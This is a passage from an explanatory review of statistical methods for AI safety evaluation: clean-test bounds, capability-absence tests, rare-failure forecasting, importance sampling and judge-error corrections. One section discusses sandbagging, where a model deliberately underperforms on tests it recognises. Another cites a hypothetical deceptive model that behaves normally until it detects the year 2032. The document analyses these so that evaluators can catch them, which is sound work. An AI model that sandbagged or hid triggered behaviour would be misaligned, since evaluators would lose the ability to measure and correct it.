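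(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 520 the bound is 0.57 percent, or 1 in 174. If the true rate were any higher, the test would have had a more than 95 percent chance of finding at least one harmful response.

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is close to 0.05, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* For 520 requests, the rule gives 0.58 percent, almost the exact figure. For 10 requests, it gives 30 percent when the exact figure is 26 percent, so small tests need the exact formula.

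This bound is one-sided, which makes sense when only a high rate would be a problem. The upper end of a two-sided 95 percent interval would be 0.71 percent, so evaluators should state which bound they are reporting.

Readers can apply the formula to any clean result if they know the number of trials. For example, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. If those runs were independent, the upper bound on the misgrading rate is 0.11 percent.

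Kaur calculates how often a system with a given harm rate would pass a test without a single harmful response. In percent:

| True harm rate | 520 requests | 2,100 requests | 10,000 requests | 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59 | 12 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 81 | 37 | under 0.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5 | 98 | 90 | 37 |

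The bound and the table are valid only if the requests are independent and the judge misses no harmful responses. If the 520 requests were 52 scenarios with ten paraphrases each, and the chatbot always treated paraphrases alike, the bound would be 5.6 percent. A judge that catches 75 percent of harmful responses, like the one in the fraud example, raises the bound from 0.57 to 0.77 percent.

Even if a bound of 0.57 percent is correct, a system that answers a million similar requests a day could give 5,700 harmful responses daily.

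### How far a clean test should shift the odds

A regulator may also want to know how much safer the system looks after a clean test than before it. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, as in DNA identification. One hypothesis is that the system has an unacceptable harm rate p, and the other is that it has an acceptable rate of half that. After a clean test of n requests, the ratio is

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n.

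For 520 requests and p = 1 percent, the ratio is 0.073, so the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of about 14. For p = 0.1 percent, the ratio is 0.77, so someone who started at even odds would still assign the higher rate a probability of 44 percent.

Solving for n gives the number of requests that a clean test needs:

| Purpose of the test | p = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
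|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep the chance of a false pass below 5 percent | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds 100-fold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The arithmetic is correct. A harm that is ten times rarer requires a test ten times as large. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which is enough for every purpose in the table if the harm occurs at a rate of 1 in 100. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it is only enough to halve the odds.

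Comparing two systems takes more data than checking one. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 requests per system to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

The shift in odds a regulator needs depends on the loss ratio L and the odds before the test. Kaur's rule for release requires odds of 1 to L or lower, so the test must cut the odds by a factor of L times the prior odds. If L is 100 and the prior odds are even, the test must cut them by a factor of 100. If the prior odds are 1 to 10, a tenfold cut is enough, and at 1 to 100 no test is necessary. A developer and a critic who agree on L can therefore disagree about whether a test was large enough if they started from different odds.

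The sample sizes also depend on setting the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable one. Suppose the unacceptable rate is 1 in 1,000 and the regulator wants a tenfold cut in the odds. This takes 4,602 requests if the acceptable rate is half as high, about 2,560 if it is a tenth as high, and about 23,000 if it is nine-tenths as high. Kaur chose a half because safety reports most often claim a 50 percent reduction. That is a good reason when comparing two versions of a system, but a release decision would be better based on the rate that is actually acceptable. The system's real rate may also differ from both the acceptable and unacceptable rates.

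The harm rates are also assumptions, since the evaluator is trying to find out the true rate. Kaur concedes that published estimates for leading models are sparse, and does not claim that any particular kind of harm is as rare as 1 in 100,000.

If the unacceptable rate is below about 1 in 72,000, a clean test of 100,000 requests cannot even halve the odds. Kaur concludes that for such harms evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. The figure of 100,000 is a judgement about how large a test is feasible. Larger tests probably are feasible, since OpenAI has already run a deception monitor on o1's responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts, according to Reichherzer and colleagues. But a test ten times as large only extends the test's reach to harms ten times as rare.

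In Kaur's results, a clean test of 520 requests at p = 1 percent carries 1.4 times as much evidence, on a logarithmic scale, as a test with one harmful response. Both tests favour a rate of 0.5 percent over 1 percent, the clean test by a factor of about 14 and the other by about 7. A single harmful response favours the lower rate because a system with a 1 percent rate would produce about five on average, and one with half that rate two or three. So the ratio does not mean that a clean test outweighs a failure here. A single harmful response counts against the system and still carries less weight than a clean test only if p is between about 0.13 and 0.27 percent.

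### Testing the claim that a capability is absent

To claim that a capability is absent, an evaluator has to choose a success rate low enough to ignore. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (2026), treat such claims as one-sided hypothesis tests. The evaluator first assumes that the system's success rate on a dangerous task is at or above the chosen threshold, say 1 percent. The evaluator concludes that the rate is lower only if the results would be improbable under this assumption.

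At the usual 5 percent significance level, the evaluator can conclude that the true success rate is below 1 percent after 299 trials with no successes, 473 with at most one, or 628 with at most two. With fewer than 299 trials, no result could support the claim. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations were too small for the thresholds implied by the policy claims that accompanied them.

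A small test also tends to fail systems that are below the threshold. In a test of 299 trials, a single success fails the system, so a system that succeeds 0.5 percent of the time would pass only 22 percent of the time. A test of 1,000 trials allows up to four successes, and the same system would pass it 44 percent of the time.

Evaluators may be tempted to extend a test after a disappointing result. Suppose an evaluator gets one or more successes in 299 trials, continues to 473 to see whether the system passes there, and continues to 628 if it still fails. A system with a true rate of exactly 1 percent would then have a 9.3 percent chance of passing at some point, instead of 5 percent.

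The *sequential probability ratio test* lets evaluators check the results after every trial without losing the guarantee. They choose two success rates, for example 1 percent for a dangerous system and 0.1 percent for an acceptable one, and track the ratio of the probability of the results so far at the first rate to their probability at the second. Each unsuccessful trial multiplies this ratio by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, and each success multiplies it by 10. If the ratio falls to 1/20, they stop and conclude that the capability is absent. If it reaches 5, they stop without clearing the system. These limits give a dangerous system at most a 5 percent chance of passing and an acceptable one at most a 20 percent chance of failing.

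A system that never succeeds would pass this test after 332 trials. A fixed-size test with the same guarantees needs 473, so the sequential test needs 30 percent fewer. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average reductions of up to 40 percent when the capability is absent.

Developers usually test for several dangerous capabilities. Suppose a system is exactly at the threshold for ten of them, and each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly clearing it. If the tests are independent, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one capability is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 percent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections for this. One of them, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent among the ten tests, so that each needs 528 clean trials instead of 299.

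Simes's correction is less strict. The evaluator ranks the ten p-values, each of which is the probability of results at least as reassuring as those observed if the true rate were at the threshold. The evaluator then compares the smallest with 0.5 percent, the next with 1 percent, and so on up to 5 percent for the largest. If any p-value is within its limit, the evaluator can reject the hypothesis that all ten capabilities are present, but needs a further step to identify which are absent.

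Such corrections matter when evaluators rule out capabilities one at a time. They are unnecessary if the developer will claim only that the system has none of the ten capabilities, and only if it passes all ten tests. A system with any of the capabilities has at least a 95 percent chance of failing that capability's test, which would block the claim.

These tests treat all trials as draws from one population of tasks. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) studies when success on some tasks can certify a capability over a whole family of tasks. It finds that when the tasks come from several environments, the number of tests needed depends on a statistical measure of how much the environments differ.

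### Positive controls and deliberate underperformance

An evaluator may also find no sign of a capability because the test was poor. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities. This is consistent with the rule of three, which only bounds how often a system succeeds with the evaluator's own prompts, tools and time. Someone with better tools might succeed far more often. A forum post, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, accuses developers of this kind of weak testing and says that outsiders do not get enough information to judge how much it matters.

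A positive control shows how often a search finds a capability that is present. If testers run 20 separate campaigns against a model that can write working malware and 18 succeed, the search misses such a model about 10 percent of the time. Provided the search never reports success against a model without the ability, one unsuccessful campaign against a new model cuts the odds that the new model has it by a factor of ten. With only 20 campaigns, however, the exact 95 percent interval for the detection rate is 68 to 99 percent, so the true factor could be anywhere from about 3 to about 80.

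Kaur adds that a search is useful only if it succeeds much more often against dangerous systems than against acceptable ones. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a search succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones, so a single unsuccessful search divides the odds that a system is dangerous by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean responses to reduce the odds as much, if dangerous systems produced harmful responses at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and acceptable ones at half that rate. If the search instead succeeded against 85 percent of acceptable systems, an unsuccessful one would cut the odds by only a third. The attack success rate against dangerous systems is 90 percent in both cases, so that rate alone does not show how reassuring a failed attack should be.

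In these calculations a whole campaign is one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts. A second trial starts from scratch with different testers or a different random seed.

Even a good positive control can mislead if the new model is *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming on a test it recognises. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a capable model would do this in every campaign, and that otherwise each campaign has a 90 percent chance of revealing the ability. A campaign then misses the ability with probability

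0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37,

so an unsuccessful one cuts the odds 2.7-fold instead of tenfold. Three unsuccessful campaigns would cut them 3.3-fold, not 1,000-fold, and further campaigns would add almost nothing, because a sandbagging model would fail them all. To make progress the evaluator needs a different kind of test, such as training the model on the task to see whether hidden ability appears.

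### Reliability beyond the reach of testing

Software engineers ran into the limits of clean tests long before language models existed. For critical flight-control software in airliners, the target was often no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this at 95 percent confidence requires 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take about 340 years on a thousand test rigs. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing could not establish such low rates in practice.

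They also rejected the popular workaround of running several separately written programs side by side. If two programs each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour with probability 1 in 10 billion. But if 1 percent of one program's failures also affect the other, the probability is 1 in 10 million. Showing that the overlap is small enough would take as much testing as before. The same objection applies to a claim that two AI safeguards that each let through 1 attack in 1,000 together let through only 1 in a million.

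Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also published in 1993. They showed that someone who starts with no firm view of the failure rate and then sees a period without failures should expect about a 50 percent chance of another failure-free period of the same length. If all failure rates seem equally plausible at the start, the chance of m more clean trials after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Under this assumption, a chatbot that has refused 520 harmful requests has about a 50 percent chance of refusing all of the next 520, but only about a 0.05 percent chance of refusing all of the next million.

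Measuring a low failure rate takes even more data than bounding it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million trials. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that language models are so widely used that failures nobody saw during development are likely to turn up after release. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate how often rare failures occur without waiting for them to happen.

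### Forecasts from the riskiest requests

A model may refuse two requests in a test even though one has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a harmful response and the other has a 1 in a billion chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance a request's *elicitation probability*. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a much larger set of requests.

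The forecast relies on extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample grow with its size. Jones and colleagues assume that each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability, in magnitude, by the same factor. Suppose that 1 request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from −6 to −4. If the pattern continues, it will be about −2.7 for 1 request in 10,000 and −1.8 for 1 in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests should then produce a harmful response about 1.7 percent of the time.

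They plot −log(−log p) for each of the ten riskiest requests in the test against the logarithm of the share of requests that are at least as risky. They then fit a straight line to these points and extend it.

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method by having a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with results from separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast misuse risk among 90,000, the forecast was that close 86 percent of the time.

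The average error was much larger, at 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If the 72 percent and the average cover the same forecasts, those that were off by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the results for all the requests, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and was too low 72 percent of the time.

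Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because the researchers could calculate it directly from the model. But a model can give the same information in many different words. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 requests, the researchers sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The average error there was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5.

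Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response across all requests. Their forecasts from 1,000 requests were off by 1.3 powers of ten on average.

The method assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. That was true by design in the experiments, but it fails when attackers change their approach. The method also assumes that the trend among the ten riskiest requests continues, which it will not if a rare type of request missing from the test works far better than the others. The researchers checked forecasts over at most three powers of ten, while going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would mean forecasting over six.

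*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a case in which any such forecast would fail. A deceptive model behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, so requests from earlier years would show no trend to extend. Hilton argues that examining a model's internal workings is more promising for such cases than testing its responses.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Developers often have a less safe version of a model, or can make one. *Importance sampling* uses it to estimate how often the safer model fails. The evaluator samples responses from the less safe model and weights each harmful one by its probability under the safer model divided by its probability under the less safe one.

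Suppose the safer model gives a particular harmful response 1 time in 10,000, and the less safe model gives it 1 time in 5. The response will appear about 100 times in 500 samples from the less safe model, each time with a weight of 1/2,000. The estimate is 100 × (1/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000, which is the safer model's true rate. Five hundred samples from the safer model would probably contain no harmful responses.

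In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made less safe models by *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations as it writes. They calculated the vector from the average difference in activations between safe and unsafe examples. They then blended the steered model with the original to keep the two from differing too much, because very uneven weights make the estimate unstable.

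Angell and colleagues tried this on 313 harmful requests and five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it complied with 1.6 percent of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary randomness, a judge found at least one harmful response for 74 percent of them. For most requests, importance sampling with 1,000 responses gave about the same harm rate as counting harmful responses among 10,000. Overall, they estimated that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

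Their comparison left out requests for which the direct count was zero, so it did not test the method on the rarest failures. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated harm rate was 5 in a trillion, too low for any feasible count to check. That estimate also applied to only one wording of the request. When another model produced 25 rewordings that were not designed to get around the safeguards, the estimate for the riskiest one was 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher.

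Angell and colleagues then used a sample of these rewrites to predict the highest risk among unseen requests, and the predictions were good. But they divided 7,725 rewrites of 309 requests at random, so nearly every original request would have had rewrites in both groups. The results are therefore only weak evidence that the method can predict risk for requests on new subjects.

Importance sampling can fail badly if the less safe model rarely produces some of the safer model's failures. Suppose the safer model in the earlier example also gives another harmful response 1 time in 10,000, but the less safe model gives it only 1 time in a million. A sample of 500 will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be half the true rate. If it does appear, its weight of 100 will make the estimate about a thousand times too high.

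Reichherzer and colleagues observed errors of this kind in a study of insecure code written by Qwen3-8B, which they had trained further to write secure code. In one task the true failure rate was 1.2 in 10,000, but their importance-sampling estimate was about 1 percent of that. None of the insecure programs found by direct counting had appeared among the failures they sampled from the less safe model.

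Their method extrapolates instead. They measured how the security training had changed the probability of each next word, then reversed and exaggerated that change until failures became common. In their main example, 124 of 1,024 responses (12 percent) failed. They used the probabilities of the words in those failed responses to calculate how quickly the failure rate was changing at that point. They then assumed that the logarithm of the rate kept changing at the same pace, and worked back to the failure rate of the security-trained model.

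That model was five and a half steps away, where one step is the size of the change that the security training made. Small errors in the slope greatly change the estimate over that distance. If the failure rate falls sixfold with each step, 12 percent becomes about 6 in a million, and if it falls sevenfold, 12 percent becomes fewer than 3 in a million.

Reichherzer and colleagues tested the method on 41 failure rates that they had also measured by direct counting, some as low as a few in 100,000. For 37 of them, the estimate was within a factor of three of the measured rate. In the case where importance sampling had failed badly, the method's estimate was only 31 percent too high. Its worst estimates were five times too high and eight times too low. All the results come from one small model and short pieces of code, so they don't show that the method works for long conversations or for harms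 that training did not target.

Other methods rely on different assumptions. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) measures failure rates at several points between a model and a less safe version and extends the trend. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses only the original model and periodically shifts sampling towards unfinished responses that look more likely to end in failure. This presumably works less well when the early part of a response gives no sign of failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* uses a method that learns which inputs cause the most errors and samples more of those. On mathematics problems generated from templates, it measured error rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of about 1 percent of the rate.

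Evaluators need a judge to recognise failures, whether they count them directly or use importance sampling. To measure a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, they need either a judge with a false positive rate well below that or people to check every response the judge flags.

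## Automated judges and detectors

Evaluators who test a model on thousands of prompts can rarely pay people to read every response. Most large safety tests therefore use automated judges, whose errors affect the reported harm rates.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges that researchers use to decide whether a jailbreak, an attempt to get around a model's safeguards, has worked. Five of them ran on the same underlying language model, so most of the differences came from their instructions and procedures. One test set had 330 responses, and people had labelled 73 of the attacks behind them as successful. The counts below follow from the percentages Mu reports for the best judge, JADES, and for a simpler one, JailbreakBench:

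| | JADES | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.2 percent | 85.5 percent |
| Successful attacks flagged | 67 of 73 | 55 of 73 |
| Failed attacks flagged | 10 of 257 | 30 of 257 |
| Success rate according to the judge | 23.3 percent | 25.8 percent |

The true rate was 22.1 percent, so JailbreakBench's estimate was less than 4 points off. The error was this small because 18 misses partly offset 30 false positives, which happens only when successful attacks are fairly common. With the same error rates, a true success rate of 1 percent would be measured as about 12 percent. Accuracy is also a poor measure of a judge's quality, since a judge that called every attack a failure would have been right 78 percent of the time.

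### Correcting the flagged rate

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. Let π be the true harm rate, f the share of responses the judge flags, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. In these symbols, the earlier formula for the expected measured rate is

f = Se × π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π) = (Se + Sp − 1)π + (1 − Sp).

Solving for π gives

π = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

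The epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges. In the earlier fraud example, the judge had a sensitivity of 75 percent and a specificity of 97.9 percent, and it flagged 5 percent of responses. The correction gives the true rate of 4 percent.

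The numerator subtracts the share of responses the judge would flag if every response were harmless. The denominator, *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags harmful and harmless responses at the same rate.

When harm is rare, the answer depends almost entirely on specificity. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 flags 6 percent of responses:

| Specificity | Corrected harm rate |
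|---|---|
| 0.97 | 3.4 percent |
| 0.95 | 1.2 percent |
| 0.94 | 0 |
| 0.93 | −1.2 percent, usually reported as 0 |

A three-point difference in specificity changes the estimated harm rate from zero to 3.4 percent. Sensitivity has little effect here. With specificity at 0.95, raising sensitivity from 0.80 to 1.00 lowers the estimate only from 1.3 to 1.1 percent.

Lee and colleagues also show when the raw rate is too high and when it is too low. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the raw rate of harm is too high whenever the true rate is below one in three, as it should be in most tests of well-defended models.

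A negative estimate can arise by chance, or because the judge's error rates were measured on responses unlike those in the test. The second may have happened when Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models for the industry consortium MLCommons. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports unsafe responses to 11.08 percent of harmful requests sent directly and 18.65 percent of those disguised by jailbreaks. Against human labels, the judge passed 16.4 percent of hazardous responses as safe and flagged 37.9 percent of safe ones. If these are ordinary false negative and false positive rates, the judge should flag about 37.9 percent of responses when all are safe, and more when some are not. Both reported rates are lower than that, so the corrected rates are negative.

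The error rates therefore can't apply to the benchmark's responses without adjustment. The human-labelled responses all came from jailbreak attempts, and may have been harder to judge than the plain refusals that make up much of an ordinary test. This would be a spectrum effect, the term in diagnostic testing for accuracy that varies with the mix of cases.

### Uncertainty from the human labels

Evaluators estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity from a *calibration set*, a collection of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. These estimates have sampling error of their own. For n judged responses and a calibration set with m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful responses, Lee and colleagues give the squared standard error of the corrected rate as approximately

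[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

Suppose the judge flags 6 percent of 10,000 responses. In the calibration set, it correctly labels 190 of 200 harmless responses and 90 of 100 harmful ones, so the corrected rate of harmful responses is 1.2 percent. Treating the judge's error rates as exact would give a 95 percent interval of 0.6 to 1.7 percent. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend, which accounts for uncertainty in those error rates and adjusts for small samples, runs from 0 to 4.2 percent.

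About 98 percent of the variance in this example comes from the 200 harmless calibration responses, so running the judge on a million more responses would barely narrow the interval. If 2,000 harmless responses were labelled and the judge's accuracy stayed the same, the interval would still run from 0 to 2.4 percent.

Evaluators can make better use of their labels by choosing which responses people read. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten harmful and ten harmless responses to estimate the error rates roughly, then dividing the remaining labels to make the interval as narrow as possible. In this example the best division is about 61 harmless responses for every harmful one.

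### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) corrects the judge's rate without needing its sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the responses, and the evaluator subtracts their rate from the judge's rate on the same sample to measure the judge's error. Suppose the judge flags 62 of 1,000 sampled responses and people find 14 harmful. The judge's rate is 4.8 points too high, so if it flags 6 percent of the other responses, the corrected estimate is 1.2 percent.

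In *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), a review of AI-generated data in economics, Dell and Rambachan explain that this approach gives valid inference even if the judge has an arbitrary bias, because the evaluator learns the judge's errors from the random sample and needs no theory of how the judge works. Without a random sample, the inference depends on assumptions about how the judge behaves in different settings.

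A refinement called PPI++ lets the evaluator choose how much to rely on the judge. The estimate is

human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other responses − judge's rate in the sample).

With λ = 0 the evaluator ignores the judge, and λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best λ is the one that minimises the variance. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive variances for these methods and prove that PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. The table applies their formulas to 1,000 random human labels and 10,000 further responses that only the judge has labelled, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The figures are standard errors in percentage points:

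| Method | True harm rate 1.2 percent | True harm rate 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.34 | 1.55 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.86 | 1.11 |
| PPI | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| PPI++ | 0.32 | 0.90 |

When 40 percent of responses are harmful, a PPI++ estimate is as precise as one from about 3,000 human labels alone. When only 1.2 percent are harmful, the judge raises almost five false alarms for every correct one. In that case, discarding the judge's labels is better than correcting them with Rogan-Gladen or ordinary PPI, and PPI++ adds only as much information as about 160 more human labels.

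This agrees with a rule of thumb in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. By that rule, a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its labels and human labels is at least 0.4, and is too poor if it is below 0.2. The judge in the table has the same sensitivity and specificity in both cases, but its squared correlation is 0.73 in the first and 0.15 in the second.

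For rare harms, the judge is more useful for choosing which responses people read. With the same 1,000 labels, people could check all of the roughly 600 flagged responses among the 10,000, plus a random 400 of the unflagged ones, which would lower the standard error to about 0.20 points. The estimate would be least certain for harm the judge misses, because each harmful response found among the 400 would represent 23 or 24 in the full set. If people found none, up to 0.7 percent of all responses could still be harmful and unflagged.

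Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, study the general form of this design, in which evaluators divide responses into groups, label a random sample from each and weight the results by group size. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro benchmark questions by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when they allocated labels in proportion to group size and 4.6 points when they gave every group the same number. A simple random sample would have had a standard error of 2.8 points, so grouping with equal allocation was less accurate than not grouping at all.

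Choi and colleagues also had eight models judge one another's answers. On MMLU-Pro, only 6 of the 56 pairings of judge and model needed fewer human labels to calibrate the judge than to check the answers directly. None did on MMMU-Pro, a similar benchmark that includes images. These results assume unlimited automatic judgments and an ideal division of labels, so real savings would be smaller. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, it was right 84 percent of the time, but calibrating it took four times as many labels as checking GPT-5.5's answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81 percent of questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate.

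These comparisons use the Rogan-Gladen correction and concern whether answers are correct, not whether they are harmful. With PPI++, using a poor judge wastes effort but barely worsens the estimate, because λ shrinks towards zero.

Rogan-Gladen has an advantage when the labelled responses are not a random sample. Suppose evaluators deliberately choose a calibration set in which half the responses are harmful. In that set the judge's false negatives outnumber its false positives, so ordinary PPI would correct for an apparent undercount of harm by raising the estimate from 6 to 8.5 percent. Rogan-Gladen would still give 1.2 percent, because it estimates the judge's error rates separately for harmful and harmless responses. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, while Chen and colleagues compare the methods on random samples, where PPI is more precise. Rogan-Gladen's advantage depends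 on the judge having the same error rates in the calibration set as in the test.

### Sharing one calibration between models

Calibrating a judge on one model's responses and reusing the error rates for the next model saves expensive human labels, but it can produce badly wrong results. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) demonstrates this by comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions with known answers. Two larger models acted as judges. They saw each answer's reasoning without the final choice and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option.

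On the 717 biology questions, both judges treated the two models very differently:

| Judge | Model judged | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Gemma 3 12B | 74.6 percent | 34.8 percent | 0.09 |
| Mistral Large | Qwen 2.5 7B | 98.8 percent | 39.5 percent | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 12B | 74.6 percent | 43.5 percent | 0.18 |
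| Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 97.5 percent | 55.3 percent | 0.53 |

Each judge rejected about a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers but almost none of Qwen's. Mistral Large may have been no better than chance at judging Gemma 3's answers, since the interval for its J on them included zero.

Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw judgments from Mistral Large and Gemma 4 put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, respectively. Correcting both models' scores with error rates from Qwen's answers widened these deficits to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and both 95 percent intervals contained only values that wrongly favored Qwen.

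When two models share a calibration, the specificity terms cancel and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. For Mistral Large, a raw difference of 12.7 points divided by a J of 0.38 gives about 33 points. As long as J is positive, the correction cannot change which model is ahead and can only enlarge the gap. If the raw difference has the wrong sign, the correction therefore makes the error larger.

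The same thing could happen in a safety test. Suppose retraining cuts a chatbot's true harm rate from 2 to 1 percent but makes its refusals longer, and the judge's specificity drops from 0.97 to 0.95. If its sensitivity stays at 0.90, the judge flags 4.7 percent of the old version's responses and 5.9 percent of the new version's. Correcting both figures with the old calibration gives estimated harm rates of 2.0 and 3.3 percent, so the safer version appears more harmful.

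In Fiedler's test, calibrating on each model separately removed the false confidence but produced intervals about 100 points wide. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but it estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points when the true lead was 4.8, and three of its four intervals excluded the true value. All of these results come from one random split of the questions into calibration and test sets, so part of that error may be due to chance.

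Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and an interval for the difference. An interval that excludes zero, as both judges' intervals did in biology, is a reason not to share calibration between models. An interval that includes zero is weaker evidence in favor of sharing. In mathematics, the models were almost equally accurate and both intervals included zero, but shared calibration still put Gemma 3 significantly behind with both judges.

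*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* finds that significance tests on uncorrected judge scores produce too many false positives. It also finds that, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk is highest when the judge and humans agree almost perfectly. This is presumably because such a judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one system comes out as significant.

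### Errors in human labels

These corrections assume that the human labels are correct. Suppose the true harm rate is 1.2 percent, and human labelers catch 95 percent of harmful responses but also mark 1 percent of harmless ones as harmful. They will find a harm rate of 2.1 percent, and even a perfectly executed correction would adjust the judge's estimate to that figure instead of the true rate.

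Taking the majority of three labels reduces errors if the labelers' mistakes are unrelated. If each labeler wrongly marks 1 percent of harmless responses as harmful, the majority will then be wrong on about 0.03 percent of them. But if all three misread the policy in the same way, they will make the same mistakes, and the majority will be no more accurate than one labeler.

Reports usually describe the quality of human labels by how well the labelers agree. *Krippendorff's alpha*, a common measure, is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Mu cites an alpha of 0.823 for JailbreakQR, one of the two test sets. The figure comes from the study that introduced that dataset and the JADES judge, in which three people sorted 400 responses into failed, partly successful and successful attacks. It means they disagreed about 18 percent as much as chance would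 predict, not that they were right 82 percent of the time. Mu then counted partly successful attacks as successes, so the figure does not directly measure agreement on the labels used to score the judges. Mu lists no agreement figure for the other test set.

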